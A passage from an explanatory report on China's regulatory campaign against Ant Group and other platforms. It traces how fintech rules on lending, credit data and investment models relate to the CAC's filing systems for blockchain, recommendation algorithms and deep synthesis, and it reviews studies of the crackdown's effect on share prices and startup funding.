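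Other provisions would have forced Ant to reorganize. A microlender working across provinces needed 5 billion yuan of paid-in capital. Only four of China's hundreds of online microlenders met the new requirements, according to Caixin (2020). Ant's lender behind Jiebei had 4 billion yuan, according to BlockTempo. An investor could also control only one such lender, and Ant controlled two.

The draft would also have limited a person's borrowing from a microlender to 300,000 yuan or a third of their average annual income over the past three years, whichever was lower. For someone on China's average disposable income in 2019, the limit would have been about 10,000 yuan. Lenders would have had to assess and control risk themselves. Caixin's *Ahead of Ant Group's Record IPO, China Tightens Online Microlending Rules* (2020) reports that, according to a source close to one of the regulators, Huabei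 and Jiebei might therefore have to separate from Alipay.

### How the 30 percent rule became binding

The microlending draft never took effect in the form that regulators published that day. China Justice Observer's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020), an entry in a database of Chinese law, still lists it as not in force. In February 2021, the banking regulator instead put the 30 percent rule into a notice on banks' online lending. The notice required internet platforms to provide at least 30 percent of any joint loan with a bank from January 1, 2022 (The Japan Times, 2021).

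The notice also limited the banks directly. A bank's joint loans with any one partner could not exceed 25 percent of its core (tier-one) capital, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Its joint loans with all partners together could not exceed half of its total lending. The regulator had clear authority over banks, so it could restrict Ant's funding without first deciding what kind of company Ant was.

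Some banks had apparently cut back before the notice came out. Caixin's *Regulator Squashes Rumors Banks Can't Work With Ant Group on Joint Lending* (2020) reported that in November 2020 the banking regulator denied rumors that it would make banks suspend joint lending with Ant. Three months later, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that banks in Zhejiang, Ant's home province, had been told to reduce joint loans on Huabei and Jiebei. It also reported that some Shanghai banks had drawn up timetables for winding the loans down, and that at least one bank in Shandong had stopped working with Ant entirely. If the report is right, banks were acting on window guidance, or informal instructions from regulators, before the rule was published. The report doesn't contradict the denial, since reducing joint loans is not the same as suspending them.

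### The rectification plan

At the December 2020 talk, regulators told Ant to:

- return to its origins in payments, make transactions more transparent and compete fairly
- run its personal credit-reporting business under a licence and protect personal data
- set up a financial holding company with enough capital, and follow the rules on dealings between related companies
- improve its governance and bring its lending, insurance and wealth management into line with prudential rules
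- follow the law in its securities and fund businesses, including when it sold loans as securities

The regulators left it to Ant to turn these demands into a plan with a timetable. Ant replied the next day, promising to set up a working group and to consult the regulators as it went along. It also promised not to raise costs for consumers or partners or lower its standards of service or risk control.

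Ant and the regulators then negotiated in private for more than three months. On April 12, 2021, the same four regulators summoned Ant again, and Pan described the resulting plan. Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) contains the full text and a commentary. The demands were now much more specific, and their legal basis varied.

The holding company requirement had the firmest basis in published law, because the State Council's decision of September 2020 required qualifying companies to apply. But Ant had planned to apply only through a subsidiary holding its licensed financial businesses. In its prospectus, it based this plan on its "understanding of the current regulatory intent" and warned that the plan might have to change. The published rules could be read as allowing this narrower application, but the talks ruled it out, and in April 2021 Ant agreed that the whole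 group would apply. This greatly widened the PBOC's supervision, which would now cover the parent company as well as the businesses that already held licences.

On payments, Ant had to give users more choice over how to pay and cut "improper" links between Alipay and its loan products. Until then, a shopper at the Alipay checkout could choose Huabei as easily as a bank card, and so borrow almost without noticing. Pan cited no specific legal provision against this design. A few months earlier, the PBOC had published draft payment rules that would have let it propose breaking up a payment company with a monopoly, according to The Standard's *Ant's valuation dives 60pc to 700b yuan amid clamp*. Alipay had about 55 percent of the mobile payment market. The draft wasn't binding, but it gave Ant a good reason to accept a smaller change than a breakup.

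The plan also required Ant to shrink Yu'e Bao, its money market fund. Regulators worried that too many savers might withdraw at once, but Pan cited no rule limiting the fund's size. The demand seems to have been based mainly on the talks.

Pan also promised to pace the work so that services would continue without a noticeable decline. Hundreds of millions of people paid and saved through Alipay, and a sudden closure like that of many P2P platforms would have harmed them. Regulators therefore needed Ant to keep operating while it changed, which gave the company some bargaining power, though much less than it had before November.

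Pekingnology pointed out that Pan's promise of "fair supervision" implied similar treatment for other companies. On April 29, 2021, the four regulators summoned 13 more platforms that ran financial businesses, including Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan, Didi, JD.com's finance arm, and Lufax, the former P2P lender. They told the companies to bring all financial activity under licences, stop tying payment tools to other financial products, obtain credit data through licensed agencies and, if they qualified, apply to become financial holding companies. In effect, the regulators made Ant's plan an industry standard without issuing a new regulation.

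The CAC took no part in these financial talks, but on April 13, 2021, it hosted a separate meeting with 34 technology companies, together with the market regulator and the tax authority. Three days earlier, the market regulator had fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. The CAC was therefore gaining experience in summoning large platforms, though over competition rather than lending. Tencent and ByteDance, which later became major AI developers, learned that year how Chinese regulators expected a company to respond to a talk.

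### The dispute over credit data

For years, Ant and Tencent had resisted the regulators' demand that they share their loan data. In 2018 the PBOC licensed Baihang Credit, a national bureau meant to collect records of online loans so that lenders could see what a borrower already owed elsewhere. P2P platforms had never been able to check this. Credit affiliates of Ant and Tencent each held 8 percent of Baihang, but in September 2019 the Financial Times reported that both companies had refused to give Baihang their loan data.

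Ant had a commercial reason not to share its borrower records with a public credit bureau. Its partner banks paid for its assessments of borrowers, which it supplied as scores on spending, wealth and credit history, without the underlying records. A bank that could get similar information from a public bureau would have needed Ant less.

The microlending draft of November 2020 would have required lenders like Ant's to connect to the PBOC's credit database. Pekingnology cites a Financial Times report from March 2021, based on anonymous sources, that Ant was still resisting pressure to share more customer data. Its listing had been suspended four months earlier, and it had publicly promised to comply with everything two months earlier.

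Regulators had a stronger legal basis on credit reporting than on most other points. A State Council regulation, which Pan cited in April, already required a licence for personal credit reporting. Ant's scoring service, Sesame Credit, had no such licence. In the April plan, Ant agreed to set up a new credit company and apply for a licence. In September 2021, Huabei started sending loan records to the PBOC's database.

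Ant and a tourism group owned by Zhejiang province would each hold 35 percent of the new company, Qiantang Credit, and most of the rest would go to other local companies, some of them state-owned. The PBOC accepted the licence application in November 2021 but had not granted the licence when regulators declared Ant's rectification largely finished in July 2023. The regulation that required the licence did not require Ant to take a provincial tourism group as a partner, so that part of the arrangement was probably negotiated privately, although no published record shows who proposed it.

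Ant's refusal to share data lasted about three years, if the press reports are accurate. Ant held out even though it was a shareholder in Baihang and the PBOC wanted it to cooperate. It gave way only after regulators had stopped its share sale and it needed their approval for several new licences at once.

### A licensed lender and a change of control

Ant moved Huabei and Jiebei into a new subsidiary, Chongqing Ant Consumer Finance, which received its licence and opened in June 2021. Han Kun had predicted in November 2020 that the draft microlending rules would push business towards consumer finance companies like this one. The banking regulator licenses these companies to operate nationwide. An expert told S&P Global that Ant would otherwise have had to apply province by province.

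The new company needed much more capital to take over the old loans. At the end of 2021, Ant and its partners planned to add 22 billion yuan, but Cinda, a large state-owned asset manager, withdrew in January 2022. The eventual increase was much smaller, as South China Morning Post's *Ant Group expands capital base of consumer finance unit* reports. The banking regulator approved it at the end of 2022, raising the company's capital from 8 billion to 18.5 billion yuan. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10 percent, and Ant kept half.

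The licensed subsidiary also needed permission for routine business. It first sold bonds in August 2025, within a 15 billion yuan quota that the PBOC had approved a month earlier, according to Caixin's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps into Bond Market With $275 Million Debut Issue* (2025).

Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. His control had come through Hangzhou Yunbo, a small company that managed two partnerships, which together held just over half of Ant's shares. He owned only 34 percent of Yunbo, but an agreement with three colleagues, including Jing and Hu, let him decide how it voted. Ant replaced this arrangement with one in which ten people, including Ma, managers and employees, would vote independently. Ma's share of the votes fell to about 6 percent, and nobody controlled the company.

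No published order had required Ma to give up control. Regulators had demanded better governance, and the PBOC's rules for financial holding companies set requirements for who could own them and how. Ant presented the change as its own decision. Regulators may have asked for it in private, or Ma may have judged that Ant would never get its remaining approvals while he controlled it. The change also delayed any new share sale, because listing rules at the time required a company to wait three years after a change of control before listing on Shanghai's main board, two years for its technology board and one year for Hong Kong.

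### The fines of July 2023

On July 7, 2023, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan (about $985 million), including confiscated earnings. The violations concerned corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, money-laundering controls and the sale of funds. The PBOC fined Tenpay, Tencent's payment company, 2.99 billion yuan on the same day. These formal penalties under published law came more than two and a half years after the first talk.

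The fine was a small part of Ant's losses. Before the suspension, some investors had valued the company at up to $320 billion. The day after the fine, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about 567 billion yuan, or less than $80 billion. Most of that drop came from the cancelled listing and the new limits on its business. The 30 percent rule and the holding-company requirement were based on published texts, but regulators had worked out many of the other changes that reduced Ant's value with the company in private.

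When regulators announced the fines, they said they had corrected most of the prominent problems at the platform companies and would move from concentrated rectification to routine supervision. China's economy was weak by then, and the government wanted private companies to invest again. This shift fits the cycle of leniency and crackdown that the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes. But Ant entered routine supervision still without approval as a financial holding company, the legal form that regulators had demanded in December 2020.

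## Registration extends from financial firms to algorithms, 2018 to 2022

While financial regulators were closing the online lenders and restructuring Ant, the CAC built filing systems for blockchain services, from 2019, and for algorithms, from 2022. The legal texts are the best place to look for borrowing from fintech regulation, but most of the wording and procedure in the CAC's rules comes from older rules on websites and online news. Financial regulators did, however, tell institutions in April 2018 to report how their AI investment models worked, almost four years before the CAC required anything similar of app operators.

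### The 2018 duty to report investment models

In 2016 China Merchants Bank became the first Chinese bank to launch a robo-adviser, a program that picks investments for a customer. In November 2017 the financial regulators published a draft rule on such programs. China Daily (2017) reported that the draft would require institutions to get approval to offer robo-advice and to report the principal parameters of their models.

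The final rule came on April 27, 2018, as one article in a much longer document, the People's Bank of China's *Guiding Opinions on Regulating the Asset Management Business of Financial Institutions* (2018). The banking and insurance, securities and foreign exchange regulators issued it jointly with the PBOC. It was mainly meant to stop institutions from guaranteeing returns on investment products and from hiding risk in layers of funds. Article 23, which a client bulletin from the Japanese bank SMBC reproduces in Chinese and Japanese, dealt with AI. An institution that used AI to manage investments had to:

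- report the main parameters of its models, and the main logic by which they allocated assets, to its financial regulator
- set up separate accounts for investors whose money the AI managed
- warn investors about the inherent flaws of the algorithms
- keep records, and monitor trading positions and risk limits
- intervene manually if faulty or overly similar algorithms set off herd behavior that disturbed the market

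The reporting duty in Article 23 was limited, with no deadline and no public list of models. By contrast, Article 25 gave institutions five working days to report the basic details of each new investment product. Article 28 left regulators to write the penalties later, but institutions had to compensate investors for losses caused by violations or mismanagement.

Licensing was the stronger control. Under Article 23, anyone who used AI to give investment advice needed an investment adviser's qualification, and non-financial companies could not use robo-advice as a cover for managing money. Licensing also seems to have mattered more in practice. In December 2021, China Merchants Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China stopped selling new investments through their robo-advisers. China Merchants' program had served over 200,000 customers and sold more than 14 billion yuan of funds.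 Both banks were in a pilot scheme for fund advice, and people in the industry told China Securities Journal (2021) that they had probably stopped to make the business comply with regulation.

### A test that came from news regulation

The CAC began with online news services. On October 30, 2017, a few weeks before the draft on robo-advisers, it published rules for those that adopt new technology. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, published an English version as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). Before adding a function that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a news service had to assess the risks itself. It then had ten working days to ask the CAC for a second assessment, which could take 45 working days. If the CAC found risks that the service had no safeguards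 against, the service had to fix them before using the function.

In November 2018 the CAC extended this test far beyond news, to almost any app in which users can talk to each other. Its security assessment rules, translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018), applied to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could move people to take part in particular activities.

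A provider had to submit an assessment report before launching such a service, or before adding technology that greatly changed the service's influence. It had 30 working days to submit one if its user numbers jumped, illegal content spread on the service, or officials asked in writing. The provider could do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The report went to the local CAC office and the police, and had to cover how the provider checked users' real identities, what logs it kept and how it would help with investigations. Officials reviewed the report on paper. They could also visit the provider or order it to redo the report.

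The rules themselves set no fine. If a company refused to do the assessment, officials would announce on a government platform that its service carried security risks, and then inspect it. Creemers points out that the rules put no new limits on what people could post. The CAC cared more about results than methods, so it could watch how different companies solved the same problem and adjust its own approach. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, thinks the government was trying to prepare for the shocks of new technology.

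These rules appeared seven months after the asset-management rules, but they share only a general idea of reporting with Article 23. Their legal basis is the Cybersecurity Law and two older sets of internet rules.

### Blockchain filing

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and its best-known use is cryptocurrency. The CAC regulated it as a way to publish information. Its rules, issued in January 2019 and in force from February 15, required providers to be able to deal immediately with prohibited content. DigiChina's *Blockchain Information Service Management Regulations* gives the text in Chinese and English.

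Within ten working days of starting a service, a provider had to report its name, the type and form of the service, its field of application and its server address through an online system. The CAC then had twenty working days to file complete papers, issue a number and publish it, or to explain why it would not file incomplete ones. The provider had to show the number prominently on its site or app. A provider that refused to file could be fined between 10,000 and 30,000 yuan.

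The CAC published the first 197 registration numbers on March 30, 2019. According to TechNode's *首批境内区块链服务项目公布 BATJ及多家机构入列* (2019), the listed companies included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, the insurer Ping An, and Lufax, then still a P2P lender. The CAC said registration did not mean it had approved a company's products or services. Three more batches brought the total to 1,015 by the end of October 2020. The system is still running, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration announced 23rd batch of blockchain information service names* records 33 more services in May 2026.

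The disclaimer and the ten working days both resemble provisions in the 2016 P2P lending measures, which the CAC's director had signed. The rest of the procedure comes from older rules for websites. The State Council's 2000 measures on internet information services (available from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency) required a permit for commercial sites and a filing for non-commercial ones. The 2005 measures on website filing prohibited anyone from running a non-commercial site in China without filing it.

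The 2005 measures also gave the telecommunications office twenty working days to complete a filing, issue a number and publish it, or to reject incomplete papers and explain why. Websites had to show the number at the bottom of the home page. The blockchain rules repeat this procedure almost word for word, including the twenty-day limit. Chinese websites therefore needed a filing that worked as a licence eleven years before online lenders had to file.

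### From content to technology

The CAC dates from 2014 and at first dealt mainly with websites, social media and the people who ran them. Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, did not fit that model, because an algorithm chose the stories for each reader. Until then, the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the algorithm rules back to this app. By 2016 Toutiao was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that it did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its readers values. People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, soon replied that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

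A year later the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block new downloads of the app for three weeks. Zhang apologized in public. Sheehan calls this a smaller preview of what happened to Ant after Jack Ma's speech. Both cases involved a defiant founder, criticism in state media, a summons and a sudden stop to the company's plans. The Toutiao case came two and a half years earlier, so the CAC can't have learned this from the Ant case.

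The CAC then prepared more systematic rules. In early 2019 it asked an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, to form a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. The committee drafted technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and finance. The people advising the CAC were therefore thinking about financial algorithms three years before the algorithm rules took effect, and some of them may well have known Article 23. By 2020 the alliance offered a certification, based on this work, for news recommendation systems.

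At the end of 2019 the CAC also issued two sets of content rules. One banned the use of deep learning to make fake news. The other required platforms to intervene manually in their lists of trending topics and to respect users' choices. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the topics that internet law should cover over the next five years. Sheehan considers this a success for the CAC, which had worked since 2017 to take charge of both topics.

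### The Didi investigation

In the summer of 2021, the CAC showed how much power it had gained. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on June 30 and raised $4.4 billion. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the CAC had suggested delaying the sale. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Didi and stopped it from registering new users. On July 4 it ordered app stores to remove the company's main app, which it accused of collecting personal data illegally. Officials from seven agencies, including the police and the Ministry of State Security, then moved into Didi's offices.

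In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than Ant would pay a year later, and fined two of its top executives 1 million yuan each. Didi had left the New York Stock Exchange the month before. It could not register new users again until January 2023, a year and a half after the review began.

Four financial regulators had stopped Ant's listing before trading began. The CAC acted against Didi when foreign investors already owned the shares, and it had much less law to rely on. The rules on cybersecurity reviews dated from 2020 and dealt mainly with equipment that operators of critical infrastructure bought. The government rewrote them afterwards, and since February 2022 an online platform that holds the personal data of more than a million users has had to pass a CAC review before it lists abroad. The PBOC and the securities regulator were among the thirteen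 agencies that signed the new rules, so financial regulators were now helping to carry out a process that the CAC led.

The case also gave the CAC a tool that recurs in its AI rules, the freeze on new users.

### The algorithm rules of 2022

The CAC published draft algorithm rules in August 2021, eight weeks after it acted against Didi, and the final rules took effect on March 1, 2022. According to Sheehan, the CAC's legal bureau appears to have written them. The CAC has limited expertise in AI and consults widely, sometimes with more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the final text and compared it with the draft in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

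The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator signed the final version, but no financial regulator did. Its first article cites laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, along with the internet measures of 2000, but no financial law.

The rules cover five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file. This test comes from the 2017 news rules. An investment app without a public forum might therefore not have to file, even if its algorithm moved large sums of money.

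Article 24 closely follows the blockchain rules. Providers must still file within ten working days of starting the service, and the requirements to report their name, form of service and field of application use the same wording. Instead of a server address, they submit the algorithm type, a self-assessment report and the text to be published. Officials have thirty working days to reply instead of twenty, and must still accept the filing if the papers are complete.

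Officials first give a provider that fails to file a warning and a deadline. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, they must temporarily bar it from updating its information and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $16,000). They can cancel a filing if the provider hid relevant facts to get it. Unlike the P2P measures and the CAC's blockchain notice, the algorithm rules contain no disclaimer that a filing is not an endorsement.

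### What the registry holds

In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) compared these filings with the user manual for companies. The public part of a filing was usually one page with six short answers, on topics such as how the algorithm works in principle.

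The filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, is typical. It gives roughly this formula for a topic's score:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Anyone who had used Weibo could have guessed the formula in the filing. The filing does not explain how to measure the three kinds of popularity. The formula has no term for human editing, although Article 11 of the rules requires platforms to intervene manually in this kind of list.

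Officials see considerably more, since the manual tells companies to name every open-source or in-house dataset used to train the model and give its source. Companies must also disclose whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a PDF. Other pages cover the algorithm's strategy and how the company prevents risks. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code or give officials direct access to the algorithms.

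It is unclear how much the CAC could do with this material. At one meeting, ByteDance's staff reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to its officials. Sheehan and Du still consider the registry a useful start, because officials had not previously known what to ask, and a rough overview of the main algorithms would help them decide what to demand next.

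### The deep synthesis rules

The rules on deep synthesis, a Chinese term for what is now usually called generative AI, took effect on January 10, 2023. The CAC first became concerned about deepfakes after a user put one actress's face on another's in a television clip in February 2019 and the clip went viral. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute argued in a report that the word "deepfake" stigmatized a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC used the new term in its draft of January 2022, and its definition also covered generated text, images, audio and virtual scenes.

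Sheehan suggests that this may have partly backfired on Tencent, since regulators had been worried mostly about face swaps and now had a rule covering nearly all generated content. It also shows that companies that had just been through the fintech crackdown could still influence the rules that followed.

The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry signed the rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must:

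- check users' prompts and the resulting content, by software or by hand
- put a digital watermark on everything they generate, and a visible label on anything that could mislead the public
- remind users to get a person's consent before editing their face or voice
- assess security if the service edits biometric features or produces content that may touch on national security or the nation's image

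Article 19 requires providers that can influence public opinion to follow the existing filing procedure in the algorithm rules, according to the text in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. It also applies this requirement to companies that supply the technology to others. This matters for AI because a developer often sells its model to app makers and has no contact with the public itself.

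The deep synthesis rules contain no fines and refer to other laws for penalties. But if a service poses a significant security risk, officials can make the company stop registering new users, as the CAC had done to Didi.

### Which features came first in finance

The table gives the first appearance of each main feature among the texts on websites, news, lending, investment and algorithms.

| Feature | First appearance | Field |
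| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials file complete papers, then issue and publish a number | Website measures, 2005 | Internet |
| Service displays its filing number | Website rules, 2000 | Internet |
| Ten working days to file | P2P lending measures, 2016 | Finance |
| Disclaimer that a filing is not an endorsement | P2P lending measures, 2016 | Finance |
| Test of influence on public opinion and power to mobilize | News technology rules, 2017 | Online media |
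| Company assesses its own risks and reports to officials | News technology rules, 2017 | Online media |
| Company reports how its model works | Asset-management rules, 2018 | Finance |

Three of the seven features appeared first in finance. The ten-day deadline is weak evidence of borrowing because ten-day deadlines are common in Chinese administration, and the 2017 news rules also use one for a different step. The disclaimer is slightly stronger evidence because the CAC had signed the P2P measures and used similar language in 2019, but any agency that publishes a list of companies has good reason to warn that it is not recommending them. Financial regulators kept both features. In a guide for financial advisers on rules that took effect in August 2020, a securities regulator gives firms ten working days to file and says that the filing does not endorse their ability or compliance.

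The duty to report how a model works is the most interesting of the three because it is a substantive part of AI regulation that appeared first in finance. The purposes differed, though. Financial regulators wanted a model's parameters and allocation logic because a bad model could lose investors' money or make many funds sell at once, while the CAC uses its registry to collect information about training data, personal information and security. Both sets of rules use the phrase "manual intervention". In Article 23 it means stopping a model that is disrupting the market, while in the algorithm rules it means adjusting what people see on a front page, as in the CAC's 2019 content rules.

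The officials' explanations also link the algorithm rules to the internet. *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a Chinese commentary on the rules, presents them as a response to a widely felt problem in internet governance. The advisers Sheehan interviewed traced the rules on delivery workers to a magazine article. No known official drafting note or speech cites robo-advisers or P2P filing as a model for the registry.

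A ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behavior or unfair competition connects the rules to the wider crackdown on technology companies. The August 2021 draft did not include the ban, but the final version did. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which was then pursuing Alibaba and other platforms, probably asked for it.

### What changed for users and companies

The clearest new right for users came from Article 17, which requires apps to let them turn off personalized recommendations, or at least choose results that do not depend on their personal characteristics. Users can also delete the tags the algorithm has attached to them. Large apps such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Taobao (a shopping app) put such switches in their settings. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, was also a reason for this, because it already gave people a similar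 choice about automated marketing. That law has far higher fines and takes precedence where it overlaps with the algorithm rules.

Some delivery companies changed their algorithms too. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery riders ran red lights to meet delivery times set by the Meituan and Ele.me apps. Article 20 of the rules now requires such companies to protect riders' pay and rest. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. In its registry filing, Meituan claimed that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Riders may not have gained much, as anecdotal reports suggest their work remained exhausting and insecure.

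Other provisions were too vague to enforce consistently. Providers must spread "positive energy" and uphold mainstream values. They may not charge customers "unreasonably" different prices, and they must give users an explanation when an algorithm has a "major influence" on their rights, but the rules do not define either term. Article 20 does not specify how much rest a rider needs, and it sets no fine of its own, so officials have to find a penalty in another law. The final version also dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

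Vague duties can still be useful to a regulator that prefers talks to fines, because almost any large platform will be violating one of them. In April 2022 the CAC started a campaign to enforce the new rules and sent the order (*Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, DigiChina) to the party's internet offices in every province.

The CAC was more relaxed about filing deadlines. A company had ten working days to file, and the CAC had thirty to reply, but the first thirty filings appeared only in August 2022, more than five months after the rules took effect. In June 2023, five months after the deep synthesis rules took effect, the CAC was still asking late companies to apply as soon as possible, according to Global Times. The lawyers interviewed in 2024 for Bit Wise said the procedures were poorly formalized and kept changing.

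## The slump after the crackdown and the softened AI rules of 2023

The deep synthesis rules already covered generated text, so the CAC had rules for chatbots before any Chinese company had a rival to ChatGPT. In April 2023 it still published a much stricter draft on generative AI, but by July it had dropped much of it. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang connects this retreat with the crackdown on platform companies, which wiped more than $1 trillion off the market value of China's largest technology firms. If she is right, the AI rules were gentler partly because the fintech and platform campaign did so much economic damage. But China had several other economic problems in 2023, not all of them caused by the crackdown.

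### A weak economy and a lost lead

During the crackdown, officials could believe that China could withstand strict rules. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Economic growth then fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Pandemic lockdowns kept people from working and shopping, and set off street protests in November and December. The property developer Evergrande defaulted, and property investment fell by 10 percent. Some local governments could not pay salaries. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

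ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind in language models despite years of heavy investment in AI. In October, the United States had restricted exports of the chips used to train large models. The restrictions did only modest damage at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but officials in Beijing could not have known that at the end of 2022.

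### What investors lost

The best evidence on share prices concerns Alibaba. On December 24, 2020, the market regulator announced that it was investigating the company for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites, and it fined Alibaba in April 2021. In *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that overall market movement does not explain. After the December announcement, Alibaba's abnormal loss was 9 to 18 percent in Hong Kong and 8 to 14 percent in New York, depending on how they measured it.

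After the record fine, the shares rose as much as 7 percent in Hong Kong and 9 percent in New York. Khoo and colleagues think investors had expected something worse. Chinese antitrust law gives little guidance on calculating penalties, so even a huge fine removed some uncertainty.

Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares fell 17 to 25 percent more than market movements would explain. The $2.8 billion fine equalled only 1.8 percent of that loss, which implies a loss of roughly $150 billion. In comparable European and American cases, fines made up 16 and 13 percent of the loss. Khoo and colleagues also built a "synthetic Alibaba" from similar companies to model the business without the case, and estimated that the case had lowered its gross profit margins by 7 to 9 percent.

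A second study, *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* by Huang, Yin and colleagues, looked at Chinese and American internet companies from 2010 to 2022. Like the first study, it found that the launch of a Chinese investigation caused a significant loss for the company involved. *Regulating big tech in China*, by Zhao, who also worked on that study, puts Alibaba's abnormal loss at 8.5 percent over seven days. European and American investigations of American platforms had almost no effect at the start, perhaps because those cases take years and their outcomes are harder to predict.

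The pandemic and the property slump cannot explain a sudden fall in one company's shares over a few days, but the Ant case might explain part of it. Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, and regulators held their second talk with Ant two days after they announced the Alibaba investigation. The short-run figures therefore probably measure the effect of the crackdown as a whole better than the effect of the antitrust case.

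The crackdown's effect is much harder to isolate over longer periods. Zhao reports that an index of Chinese internet companies listed in the United States fell by 52.2 percent between February 2021 and March 2022. That period included the antitrust cases, the Didi investigation and new data laws, but the economy also worsened.

### Venture funding and new firms

A government that wants growth should worry more about new companies than about Alibaba's shareholders. The most careful study of new companies after the crackdown is *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on the antitrust guidelines for platforms that took effect on February 7, 2021. The guidelines restricted exclusive deals, price discrimination and acquisitions by large platforms, which should have made room for new competitors.

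Rong and colleagues divided Chinese business into 168 industries. In 41 of them, six big platform companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com) already had a strong presence through their own businesses or their investments. The other 127 served as a control group. The data covered 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments in the year before the guidelines and the year after. Comparing the changes in the two groups would cancel out the effect of a lockdown or a fall in consumer spending if it hit both groups equally.

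The final version of the study found that monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to the others, and new firms by 17.37 percent, according to Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. Most of the drop was in early-stage funding. The working paper had slightly larger estimates, and its averages show where the gap came from:

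| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

Investment in the exposed industries fell by only 10 percent, a drop that is not statistically significant. The gap between them and other industries opened mainly because investment in the others rose sharply. For the country as a whole, 2021 was a record year, as the title of Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022) indicates. In its first year, then, the crackdown seems to have steered investors away from consumer internet businesses more than it reduced investment overall.

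New firms became rarer in both groups, so something besides the guidelines also contributed. It could have been the economy or the delay before young companies appear in databases.

Rong and colleagues tested their result in several ways. The two groups had followed similar trends before February 2021. When they picked 41 industries at random 500 times, the average effect was close to zero. The result also held when they dropped education, where a separate ban on for-profit tutoring had destroyed much of the industry, and when they compared each exposed industry only with the one most similar to it.

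These tests make the pandemic an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, but they can't rule it out, because the exposed industries included travel, food delivery and games, which lockdowns affected in unusual ways. The study also can't separate the effect of the antitrust guidelines from that of the rest of the crackdown, since officials were acting against Ant and Didi in the same two years. The data end in January 2022, before the worst of the slump, so they can't show how much the crackdown contributed to the weak economy that Beijing faced when ChatGPT appeared.

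Figures for later years are more dramatic and less reliable. Fortune (2024) repeated a Financial Times report that the number of companies founded in China had dropped from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The numbers came from the data company IT Juzi, whose founder replied that it selects which companies to include and finds many new ones late. A more plausible measure comes from the founder of another data company, who says in *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) that about 12,700 firms received private equity investment in 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2018.

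Some of that decline had causes other than Chinese regulation. The value of funding rounds that involved American venture investors fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, which S&P Global (2024) attributes partly to American restrictions on investing in China. Groenewegen-Lau, in *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*, blames a combination of the crackdown, slow growth, and the trade and technology war with the United States. No study has separated the effects of these three factors for 2022 and 2023.

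### The April draft and the July measures

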